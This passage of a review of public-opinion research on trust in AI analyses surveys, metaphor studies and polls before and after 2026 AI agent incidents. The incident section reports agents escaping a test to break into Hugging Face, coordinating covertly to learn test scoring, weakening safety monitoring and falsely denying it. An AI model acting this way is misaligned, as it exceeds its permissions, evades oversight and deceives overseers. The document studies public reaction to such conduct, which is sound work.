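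Researchers could compare the remedies in an experiment where an AI causes the same loss either by mistake or by knowingly breaking a rule, followed by an apology, an explanation, an approval step or nothing. They would need to measure both how much people say they trust the AI and whether they keep relying on it. They would also need to vary whether the AI behaves better afterwards, because a remedy harms users if it restores their trust in an AI that is still deceiving them.

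## Surveys of fear, trust, use and support for regulation

Surveys measure what people already believe about AI and which of those beliefs tend to go together, while experiments test how people react to a particular machine or text. People who think AI is dangerous trust it less and are much more likely to want its development slowed or banned. Many people use AI despite having doubts about it. People who describe AI in human terms tend to trust it slightly more.

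### Beliefs about AI that can feel

The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked American adults about AI minds in the 2021, 2023 and 2024 waves of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. People who think AI is sentient see experience in it, meaning they believe it can feel. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), who analysed the first two waves, argue that such beliefs may affect whether people accept new technologies and whether they trust AI too much or too little.

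In the third wave, which questioned 1,099 people in November and December 2024, 17% said that sentient AI already existed, 45% said it did not and 38% were unsure (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*). Among those with an opinion, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 62% in 2023 and 58% in 2021. The 4-point increase since 2023 is within the margin of error for two surveys of this size, but the 8-point increase since 2021 is less likely to be due to chance.

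Too few people believe that today's AI has feelings for that belief to explain most of the support for a ban. Supporters may fear what a sentient AI would do to people, or they may not want to create something that can suffer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a moratorium on artificial experience for the second reason, and his proposal inspired some of the survey's later questions about bans.

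*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) also found that people saw more mind in existing AI, and felt more threatened by it, in 2023 than in 2021. They became especially likely to credit AI with analytical thinking, which is closer to perceived agency than to perceived experience. But opinion was mostly stable, and only nine of the 93 comparisons between the two years showed a statistically significant change. The increase in support for a ban was not significant.

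The two surveys don't establish that people felt more threatened because they saw more agency in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the surveys, and respondents in 2023 also reported seeing more news and stories about AI. Both averages could have risen even if no individual had changed their mind about both agency and threat, for example if ChatGPT's reasoning impressed some people while articles about job losses alarmed others.

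### Who wants to slow or ban advanced AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) studied how perceived risk and trust relate to policy views. It used a separate AIMS survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, first described in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023).

Respondents rated most statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Of the four that measured perceived risk, people agreed most that robots and AIs may harm future generations (an average of 5.07) and least that AI is likely to cause human extinction (3.86). Questions about trust in AI itself covered chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. Other questions covered trust in governments and in AI companies, including whether the makers of language models put safety over profits.

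Bullock and colleagues combined the policy questions into two scores. The score for slowing AI development, which covered public campaigns and government regulation, averaged 4.79. The score for banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train such AI, and sentient AI averaged 4.71. People therefore leaned towards both kinds of restriction, though not strongly.

The table shows how each belief related to these scores among people who were alike on the other beliefs in the table and on characteristics such as age, sex, income and politics.

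| Belief | Support for slowing AI development | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is risky | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.18 | −0.16 |

These figures are standardised coefficients, which express differences in both variables in standard deviations. One standard deviation was 1.62 points for perceived risk and 1.63 points for support for bans. A person whose risk score was 1.62 points higher than another's would therefore tend to score 0.59 × 1.63, or nearly a full point, higher on support for bans. The same calculation for trust in AI gives a fall of only about a quarter of a point.

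Perceived risk was also the strongest predictor of a person's policy views. Background characteristics alone explained 6% to 8% of the variation in the two scores. Adding the three kinds of trust raised this to 28% for slowing AI and 20% for bans, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46% for both.

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with more trust in government favour regulation. That is true only when comparing people who trust companies and AI equally. In practice, people who trust government also tend to trust companies (a correlation of 0.50) and AI (0.39), and both of those go with less support for slowing AI down. Using the coefficients from the model without perceived risk, the overall relationship between trust in government and support for slowing AI is roughly:

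0.23 − (0.27 × 0.50) − (0.37 × 0.39) = −0.05

The first number is the relationship among people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI, and the other two terms adjust for the usual differences in those levels. The result is close to zero, so trust in government alone is almost useless for predicting whether a voter wants AI slowed down.

Another problem is that two of the three questions measuring trust in government asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and people who think regulation would work have an obvious reason to support it. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, its coefficient fell to 0.08 for both slowing AI and bans. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, reports that people generally support AI regulation despite low to middling trust in governments or technology companies to manage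 AI well.

Trust in AI companies and trust in AI itself were strongly correlated (0.67). People's trust in the companies may shape their trust in AI, or the reverse. Vanneste and Puranam's theory predicts that this correlation will weaken as AI seems more agentic, but Bullock and colleagues did not test whether it was weaker among people who saw more mind in AI.

The questions about risk also didn't cover what people were afraid of. A respondent could agree that AI may harm future generations because she expects it to disobey its developers or because she expects employers to replace workers with it. Either fear would raise her risk score, but only the first concerns misaligned behaviour.

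### Metaphors for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." because people may find it hard to say how much of a mind they think AI has. The researchers collected 11,790 usable answers over 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, with new participants each month.

The researchers sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. The most common compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) or a search engine (9%). Others compared it to an assistant, a child, a genie or a god. Only 0.5% compared it to a thief, usually because respondents thought AI stole people's work.

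To decide whether a metaphor was human-like, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to estimate which pronoun would fit it best:

score = log (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

A score above zero means a human pronoun is more likely. For example, "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is more natural than "it is a teacher". The researchers also scored how warm and how competent each metaphor made AI sound by comparing its meaning with lists of words associated with those qualities.

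The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. People compared AI more often to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. Warmth scores rose by 41%, while competence scores fell by 8%. The 41% rise is hard to interpret because the warmth score runs from −1 to 1. A hypothetical rise from 0.05 to 0.07 would be a 40% increase but might reflect only a slight change in what people wrote.

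The trend also may not mean that more people thought AI had a mind. Chatbots became better at conversation over these months, and "assistant" became a common name for them. Someone who compares AI to a teacher may only mean that it answers questions. One participant wrote that AI was like a professor "because it always has the answer", which could also describe an encyclopedia.

After completing the sentence, participants rated their trust in AI and their willingness to use it in future. Frequent use of AI tools was the best predictor of both, followed by warm and competent metaphors. People who chose human-like metaphors also reported somewhat more trust and willingness to use AI. Background characteristics and AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%.

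Trust seems to have depended more on what kind of human or other being people compared AI to than on whether it was human. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it much less than those who compared it to a friend, though both are human. This fits McKee and colleagues' finding that people care whether a machine's interests match their own. Participants who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, even after the researchers accounted for how warm and competent the metaphors sounded.

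Overall, participants who used more human-like metaphors for AI trusted it more. Women and non-binary participants used more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less, possibly because their metaphors implied less warmth and competence. Older and non-white participants also used more human-like metaphors, but trusted AI more. A person's use of human-like metaphors is therefore a poor guide to their trust in AI unless one also knows how warm and competent those metaphors make it seem.

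Cheng and colleagues recruited all their participants through Prolific, a paid-survey website. Their sample matched the American population on gender, ethnicity, education and age, but people on Prolific may still differ from the public in their views on AI. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS survey both to their usual sample and to 1,510 people from Prolific. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. In the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample. The Prolific respondents also saw less risk in AI, and 57% of them supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% of the usual sample.

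Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI did not explain most of these gaps, so adjusting for those characteristics would not remove them. Cheng and colleagues' participants may therefore have been more at ease with AI than the public. The reported trend could still be accurate if Prolific's users differed from the public in the same way throughout the period.

### Fear and optimism in Japan and Britain

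Most of this research comes from the United States, and its results may not hold elsewhere. For *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed 2,195 people in Japan and 1,040 in the United Kingdom in November 2024. Respondents rated their trust in artificial intelligence from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), averaging 3.41 in Japan and 2.48 in the UK.

The table gives the average answer to each question on a seven-point scale. It also shows how much higher or lower trust in AI was for each extra point on a question, among people who gave similar answers to the others.

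| Question | Average in Japan | Average in the UK | Change in trust per point, Japan | Change in trust per point, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism about AI | 4.30 | 3.65 | +0.22 | +0.37 |
| "AI scares me" | 4.48 | 4.88 | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Trust in university scientists | 4.19 | 4.76 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Trust in government | 3.36 | 2.85 | +0.14 | +0.10 |
| Trust in other people | 3.12 | 3.52 | +0.11 | +0.09 |
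| Knowing how AI can help | 3.79 | 3.53 | +0.07 | +0.02 (not significant) |

In both countries, people who feared AI more trusted it less, but optimism was more strongly related to trust. In the UK, someone who answered 6 to "AI scares me" would trust AI about 0.6 points less than an otherwise similar person who answered 2. The same difference in optimism would correspond to about 1.5 points more trust. But the optimism score averaged eight questions, some about how comfortable people were with AI in daily life and at work. Being comfortable with AI is close to trusting it, so the optimism score would be related to trust even if hopes for the future had no effect on trust.

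In both countries, people with more trust in their government, scientists and other people also trusted AI more. Pickering and colleagues suggest that people who don't know how AI works may judge it partly by the institutions that develop and regulate it. Another possibility is that some people are more trusting in general. The researchers accounted for trust in other people, which reduces this problem, but a single question can't fully measure how trusting someone is.

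A relationship that holds within each country may not explain the difference between the countries. People in the UK trusted scientists more than people in Japan did, which would predict higher trust in AI, but they trusted AI less. Differences in optimism and fear account for only part of the gap in trust in AI. Applying the British figures to the differences in the averages gives 0.65 × 0.37 for optimism and 0.40 × 0.16 for fear, or about 0.3 points of the 0.93-point gap. The Japanese figures give about 0.2 points.

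People in the two countries may also use the scale differently. On seven of the survey's eight seven-point measures, including trust in AI, the Japanese average was closer than the British average to 4, the middle of the scale. If Japanese respondents tend to avoid extreme answers, they would seem to trust AI more than the British even if their opinions were similar. The exception was trust in other people, where the Japanese average was lower and further from the middle.

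The two countries also differed on jobs. Among employed people in Japan, trust in AI was slightly higher, by 0.07 points, for each point of agreement that AI would replace them. In the UK there was no clear relationship. Neither result fits well with the idea that people distrust machines that threaten their livelihoods. Pickering and colleagues suggest that automation may seem less threatening in Japan because the population is ageing and workers are scarce. A simpler explanation is that people who think AI could do their whole job must think it is very capable, which may raise their trust in its abilities even if they wish it did not exist.

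In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a conflict of interest mattered more to Chinese participants than to American ones. This is another reason not to assume that a result from one country describes the public in general.

### What worries people most

*What's scaring people about AI?*, an article by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, describes a survey that, unlike those above, compared the fear that AI might act on its own with more ordinary worries. In October 2025, 403 Americans read short explanations of 16 possible problems with AI and rated their concern about each from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned).

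Respondents worried most about misinformation, followed by scams and manipulation, and then by authoritarian governments using AI to control people. In all three, people use AI to harm others, and the AI does what its users want. Job losses came fourth and the concentration of power fifth.

Problems involving machine autonomy ranked lower. Weapons that choose and kill their own targets were sixth, and handing more and more control to AI was seventh. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, was thirteenth. AI suffering ranked last by a clear margin, which suggests that most people who want to ban sentient AI are not mainly trying to protect it.

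The top three concerns stood out, but the other 12 had similar scores, so their order is less informative than it seems. Superintelligence may therefore worry people almost as much as job losses do. On average, participants were at least "somewhat concerned" about everything except AI suffering.

The explanations may also have affected the ratings. The misinformation explanation described a real Russian campaign that used AI bots to impersonate Americans, while the superintelligence explanation asked people to imagine a billion AIs working together. Participants may have given higher ratings to problems that had already happened. The survey came before the AI agent incidents of 2026, and none of its 16 problems was simply an AI system deceiving its users or breaking its rules.

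### Using AI without trusting it

AI use often doesn't fall quickly when trust does, which suggests that distrust doesn't stop people from using it. In October 2026, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of people in Britain used AI every week, despite concerns that centred on privacy and trust.

That result doesn't prove that the same people both use and distrust AI, since half the country might use it happily while the other half worries. But the two groups must overlap if their shares add up to more than 100%. For example, if 70% of people distrusted AI and 50% used it every week, at least 20% would do both.

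Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, studied this combination directly in the United States. They use "trust paradox" to mean that people are more willing to use a technology than their trust in it would suggest. Their study covered armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation.

Kreps and colleagues first ran a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions that differ in several features at once. Because the researchers vary the features independently, they can estimate how much each one affects people's answers. A patient might accept a surgical system for its accuracy despite disliking its autonomy, and a conjoint experiment can separate the two effects. In a second experiment, Kreps and colleagues investigated why people would use AI they don't trust. Pickering and colleagues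 report that Kreps's team found that people often support AI because they expect future versions to be more capable and trustworthy.

It is hard to say exactly how far willingness exceeds trust, because the two are measured with different questions. Someone who rates her support for self-driving cars at 5 out of 7 and her trust in them at 4 may just require more evidence before saying that she "trusts" a machine than before saying that she supports its use. Also, most people never choose to deploy an armed drone or a police surveillance system, so their support for such systems is a form of acceptance rather than the reliance shown by someone who asks a chatbot for help every week.

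People can have good reasons to rely on a system they don't trust. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has little to lose if it is wrong, and she can see whether the ingredients make sense. She might still refuse to tell the same chatbot about her debts. A general survey question about trust in AI combines these situations, while usage figures include only the recipe request.

Many people also worry more about AI's effects on society than on themselves. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 55% were highly concerned about its effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Someone who fears that AI-generated videos will distort an election won't prevent this by giving up the chatbot she uses to correct her letters.

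### Why these surveys don't show that agency causes distrust

In surveys, as in experiments that only measure people's existing beliefs, distrust may lead people to call AI dangerous, rather than the reverse. Use and trust can also influence each other. In Bullock and colleagues' data, people who encountered AI more often trusted it more (a correlation of 0.49), but experience may have increased their trust, or trust may have led them to try AI.

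A third factor could also affect both beliefs. Suppose that unease about new technology has a correlation of 0.6 with thinking that AI has goals of its own, and −0.6 with trusting AI. Trust and the belief about goals would then have a correlation of 0.6 × −0.6, or −0.36, even if neither affected the other. Researchers can account for such a factor only if they have measured it well.

Asking about everything in one questionnaire adds to the problem. Some people tend to agree with any statement. Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk and support for bans using only statements where agreement gave a higher score, so such people would make the two seem more closely related than they are. In Cheng and colleagues' study, everyone wrote a metaphor for AI before rating their trust in it, and someone who had just called it a thief may have felt obliged to give it a low score.

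These problems would make a correlation between perceived agency and distrust hard to interpret, but the surveys hardly provide one. Bullock and colleagues measured perceived danger and Pickering and colleagues measured fear, but neither group asked whether the danger or fear came from anything like a mind or goals. The study of metaphors came closest to measuring perceived agency, and found slightly more trust among people who described AI in human terms. The AIMS survey that Bullock and colleagues used also asked about AI sentience, but they left those answers out of their analysis. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether trust was lower among people who thought AI could feel.

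## Public opinion before and after the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Most experiments use invented stories, but these were real cases of AI misconduct, so polls taken before and after them might show how the public reacts. Americans had already become more negative about AI by the spring. Pollsters who asked identically worded questions before and after July found at most a modest further change. Several reports of rising concern date from September, when AI researchers and companies were also issuing warnings.

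### The incidents

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026), neither company knew about it at first. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

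OpenAI later disclosed other cases, 19 in all by 16 October, according to Fortune. On 20 October, it described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a security test. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic wrote that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

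All of these agents acted without human supervision, but they failed in different ways. The attack on Hugging Face looks like an integrity failure, since the agents broke out of their limits to pursue something nobody had asked for. The Anthropic cases are more mixed, because a reader could reasonably blame the people who set up the test. The false denial is the clearest case of deception, but OpenAI disclosed it only after the interviews for the polls discussed below. Those polls can therefore show how people reacted to agents that broke into systems, but not how they reacted to the false denial.

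It is also unclear how much detail the public knew. On 2 September, PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) explained the subject to a general audience. Someone who read only that headline would learn that the agents had acted alone, but not why, or whether they had disobeyed anyone.

### The same questions before and after July

The table gives three American comparisons in which pollsters asked about the same thing on both sides of July 2026.

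| Poll and answer | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 55% (19–23 March) | 53% (published 30 September) |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | Below 39% (first asked in March) | 36% (August), 39% (17–20 September) |
| Rutgers: angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August) |

The first comparison, between two Quinnipiac University polls, is the most useful. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by phone in March and asked whether they expected AI to do more good than harm. Quinnipiac asked the public again in September and described the result as "little changed". The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times. If the September sample was about as large as the March one, the results are compatible with anything from a 7-point fall in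 pessimism to a 3-point rise, so the incidents are unlikely to have caused a large increase in pessimism on this question.

However, the question may miss some changes in opinion because it is about daily life. Someone who reads that AI agents attacked a software platform might decide that AI is dangerous for companies or for the country without expecting it to harm her daily life. The Reuters/Ipsos question is about society, and the share of people giving a negative answer rose by 3 points between August and September, which is within the margin of error for two polls of about 1,200 people each. Both polls took place after the break-in at Hugging Face, so comparing them doesn't show how opinion changed in July.

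Reuters adds that the September figure was the highest since the question was first asked in March. A rise of 2 or 3 points since the spring would be consistent with both this and the Quinnipiac results. Only 11% of people in the September poll said AI was having a positive impact. About half were unsure or did not answer, and might still take a side if there were more incidents.

The increase in anger is larger, but much harder to date. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares August 2026 with late 2024, so the anger could have grown at any time in between. People who feel betrayed are likely to be angry, whereas people who are only worried may not blame anybody. But angry respondents might blame an employer for replacing their colleagues, or a technology company for using their photographs, rather than an AI system for breaking its rules.

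None of the three questions is about trust, and their answers can change while trust stays the same. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people in the Quinnipiac University Poll who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by 11 percentage points. Yet the share who thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time hardly changed, and was 21% in March. People seem to have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on their lives without thinking that its answers had become less reliable.

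Quinnipiac also phones a new sample of people each time, so it can't show who changed their minds. The Annenberg Public Policy Center is better placed to study this because it interviewed the same 1,241 Americans in February–March and June–July 2026. If it interviewed them again, it could see whether those who had heard about the incidents changed their minds more than those who had not. Even then, people who follow AI news might differ from others in ways that affect their opinions.

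### Opinion had already soured

Several polls found that Americans had become more negative about AI. Some of these polls were taken before the incidents, and the rest probably were too. The table shows how the share of people giving each answer changed.

| Poll and answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
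| Quinnipiac: AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac: the government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Pew: AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |

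The first row shows that pessimism about daily life rose far more in the year before the incidents than it could plausibly have risen after them. Some of this increase came from people who previously had no opinion, whose share fell from 18% to 11%. The share expecting more good than harm also fell, from 38% to 34%.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of people who said AI did more harm than good rose by 8 points in a year. The article doesn't give the interview dates, but Gallup conducted earlier rounds of this annual survey in the spring, so the rise probably came before the break-in at Hugging Face. The other results also suggest more ordinary causes than the incidents. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%, and the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%. Both questions are about what companies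 do with AI, rather than what AI does by itself.

The change in Gallup's results also depends on the starting year. In 2023, 40% of people already thought AI did more harm than good, so the 2026 figure was a return to an earlier level after two better years. By contrast, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. ChatGPT came out about two weeks before the 2022 survey, so most people probably got to know it between that survey and the 2023 one.

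Pew's overall figure was stable, but opinion changed within age groups. Between June 2025 and June 2026, concern rose from 47% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 52% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The share of younger people who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. If a poll in late 2026 found that young adults were unusually hostile to AI, the incidents would be an unlikely explanation, because the trend had started earlier.

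Americans were also uneasy about unsupervised AI before the summer. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), based on a Pew survey from the same week of June, reports that people were open to letting AI handle many healthcare tasks, but most did not want it to work without human oversight. It also reports that 60% were uncomfortable with its use for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Only 3% wanted to rely on AI alone, while 81% wanted both AI and a human. People who already felt this way may have seen the incidents as confirmation, in which case their poll answers would have changed little.

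### Reports of rising concern in September

Several pollsters nevertheless reported growing or widespread concern in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from 18–21 September. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed what it called "a series of warnings about the risks posed by artificial intelligence this week". On 18 September, CBS News's *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

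The CBS result comes closest of these to measuring fear of machine agency, but it gives only the level of that fear in September and doesn't show that it had increased. Some respondents could have had this fear for years because of films. To measure the effect of the incidents, CBS would have needed to ask the same question before July.

The increases that YouGov reported are difficult to attribute to the incidents alone because they also followed warnings about AI. Earlier in September, a researcher had left Anthropic because he feared that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, another scientist at the company, had put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%. Major AI companies were also calling for slower development and more oversight, and 69% of people in the Reuters poll said they had followed that news. These warnings could have raised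 concern even without the incidents, since reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

Because the sudden increase came in mid-September rather than early August, it points more towards the warnings than the break-in. The incidents may still have caused some of it, since news about them took time to spread and experts may have issued some of their warnings in response. The Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its September results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which combines the two causes.

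Party politics is another possible cause. In the September YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats said the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats, 42% of independents and 28% of Republicans were already very concerned about AI. The questions differ, so the small increases mean little, but the similar gaps suggest that the incidents did not create the divide.

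Democrats used to trust AI more than Republicans did. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with about 45% of Republicans. Donald Trump returned to the presidency soon afterwards, and Democrats may have become less comfortable with AI because they associated it with his administration. If so, some of the decline in support for AI reflects opinions about the government rather than about how AI agents behave.

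### Why different polls can't be combined

Comparing one company's poll from the spring with another's from the autumn is an unreliable way to fill the gaps, because it can produce almost any trend. For example, YouGov found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. A later poll by AP-NORC, which Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported on 8 October, put the figure at 64%. Comparing the two would make it seem that people became more relaxed after the incidents.

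Another pair of polls suggests the opposite. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. In October, 57% told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that AI was bad for society. But 27% in the YouGov poll had expected equally positive and negative effects, and many of them might have called AI bad if given a simpler choice.

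*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of American opinion on AI and finds that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, as 37% did in a Pew survey. More people gave a negative answer than a positive one in all five surveys, so this general finding doesn't depend on how the question is worded, but an estimate of how far opinion moved between June and October does depend on the wording.

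Two polls from one organisation can also be hard to compare if they ask different questions. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Gottfried, Anderson and Park, 2026) reports that more people worried that AI was moving too fast, based on a Pew survey of 5,273 Americans on 12–18 October. Pew's June survey had found almost no change in concern over the previous year, but that result came from a question about how people felt about AI in daily life. Much of the October survey was about AI's effects on different parts of society over the next 20 years. People may have become more pessimistic about those effects before June, so the two surveys don't establish that opinion turned between June and October.

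### What people were afraid of

The October results also suggest that much of the new concern was not about misbehaving agents. Gottfried, Anderson and Park found sharp increases in the share of people who expected AI to harm the environment and school education, with young adults driving both. Data centres' use of electricity and water, and pupils' use of chatbots for homework, are more likely reasons for these worries than an agent breaking into a company's servers.

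The September Quinnipiac University Poll included more direct questions about agents. It found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In the Clearer Thinking survey of October 2025, misinformation and scams also worried people more than loss of control did. The two surveys used very different questions, but neither suggests that autonomous agents had become the public's main fear.

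More than a third of Americans may have been worried about agents, since a person could fear both dangers and consider misuse slightly worse. Quinnipiac also had no earlier result for this question, so the share may have been much lower than 33% before July. And some incidents could fit either category. People at OpenAI set up the test and the agents chose to attack Hugging Face, so a respondent might blame autonomous agents for the harm or a company for using AI carelessly.

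Questions about hacking are similarly ambiguous. In October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI leading to hacking into secure systems, compared with 65% who feared significant job losses, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). The incidents may have made hacking seem more likely, but people could also have been thinking of criminals who use AI to steal passwords, a danger that existed before the summer.

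A British question from September is even more ambiguous. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence* (2026) asked in a single question about AI companies' ability to control their models and to prevent people from using them to hack confidential data. A respondent who thought companies could control their own agents but couldn't stop criminals from misusing them could give only one answer. Two separate questions would show whether the public worries more about companies losing control of their models or about people misusing them.

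Jobs and privacy were prominent concerns before the incidents. In a Fox News poll that Balara (2026) reported in April, 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 13% thought it helped, while 56% thought it hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped. Voters were much less negative about AI's effect on their own lives, with 30% saying it hurt and 26% saying it helped.

People who worried about work also tended to be more pessimistic about AI overall. In May, YouGov found that 74% of people who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their families relied on were pessimistic about its long-term effects on society, compared with 35% of those who were not worried at all. Fear of losing a job may make people pessimistic about AI, but people who dislike AI for other reasons may also be more likely to worry about their jobs.

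People can fear both losing work to AI and losing control of it. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritise both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In the Reuters poll, 73% said the companies had not done enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm. These results suggest that many people hold AI companies responsible even when agents act by themselves. This is some evidence against Vanneste and Puranam's idea that people pay less attention to the designer as AI seems more agentic, although neither pollster asked how much agency people saw in AI.

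### The self-driving car crash of 2018

An earlier accident gives some idea of how long a change in opinion might last. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators found that the car had detected her but failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver had been looking at a phone.

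AAA, an American motoring organisation, had been asking people whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The share who said yes rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the crash, and was still 71% in January 2019. Each survey covered about 1,000 people, so the initial increase is larger than chance would normally produce.

The crash may not have caused all of the increase. In early 2017, 78% of people had said they would be afraid. That figure fell by 15 points in the year before the crash, without any comparable good news, and then rose most of the way back after it. Opinion may have been unstable, or the late-2017 survey may have reached unusually confident people. A Tesla driver had also died in California that March while using Autopilot, so people were responding to more than one accident.

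The 2018 Uber crash was a competence failure, because the car did not recognise what was in front of it. The attack on Hugging Face was closer to an integrity failure, which might be expected to damage trust more. Yet the repeated polls suggest a smaller reaction in 2026 than in 2018. This comparison is a poor test of the theory, because the two events differed in many other ways. The crash killed someone, and anyone could imagine being in the car or in front of it. Most people have never used Hugging Face, and reports of the break-in described no injuries.

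AAA asked about the kind of machine that had caused the accident, whereas most pollsters in 2026 asked about AI in general, which includes chatbots, medical scanners and recommendation systems. A person who became afraid of AI agents might still have given the same answer about AI as a whole. Pollsters would have matched AAA's approach more closely by asking people, before and after July, whether they would let an AI agent use their computer unsupervised.

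### Votes, lawsuits and support for safety standards

Political opposition to AI grew more visible after the incidents, but it is only partly a response to machines acting by themselves. On 3 November, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire reported that voters sided against the data centres on nearly all of these measures. The news organisation Capital B reported that opponents were concerned about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

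This opposition was already strong in the spring. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community and 24% supported one. Among those opposed, 72% cited electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. In October, a poll in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found that 66% opposed building new data centres. The October question was not limited to people's own communities, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign of a surge.

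Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so its poll could not have detected opposition based on a fear of AI itself. Some voters may also have used the ballot to protest against AI, because someone alarmed by the break-in could not vote on how OpenAI tests its agents but might have been able to vote against a data centre outside her town. The incidents may therefore have affected the results, though local concerns are enough to explain them.

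California's lawsuit against OpenAI responds much more directly to something agents did on their own. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The complaint treats the attack as the company's failure, but this is weak evidence of whom the public blames, because the state could not have sued the agents.

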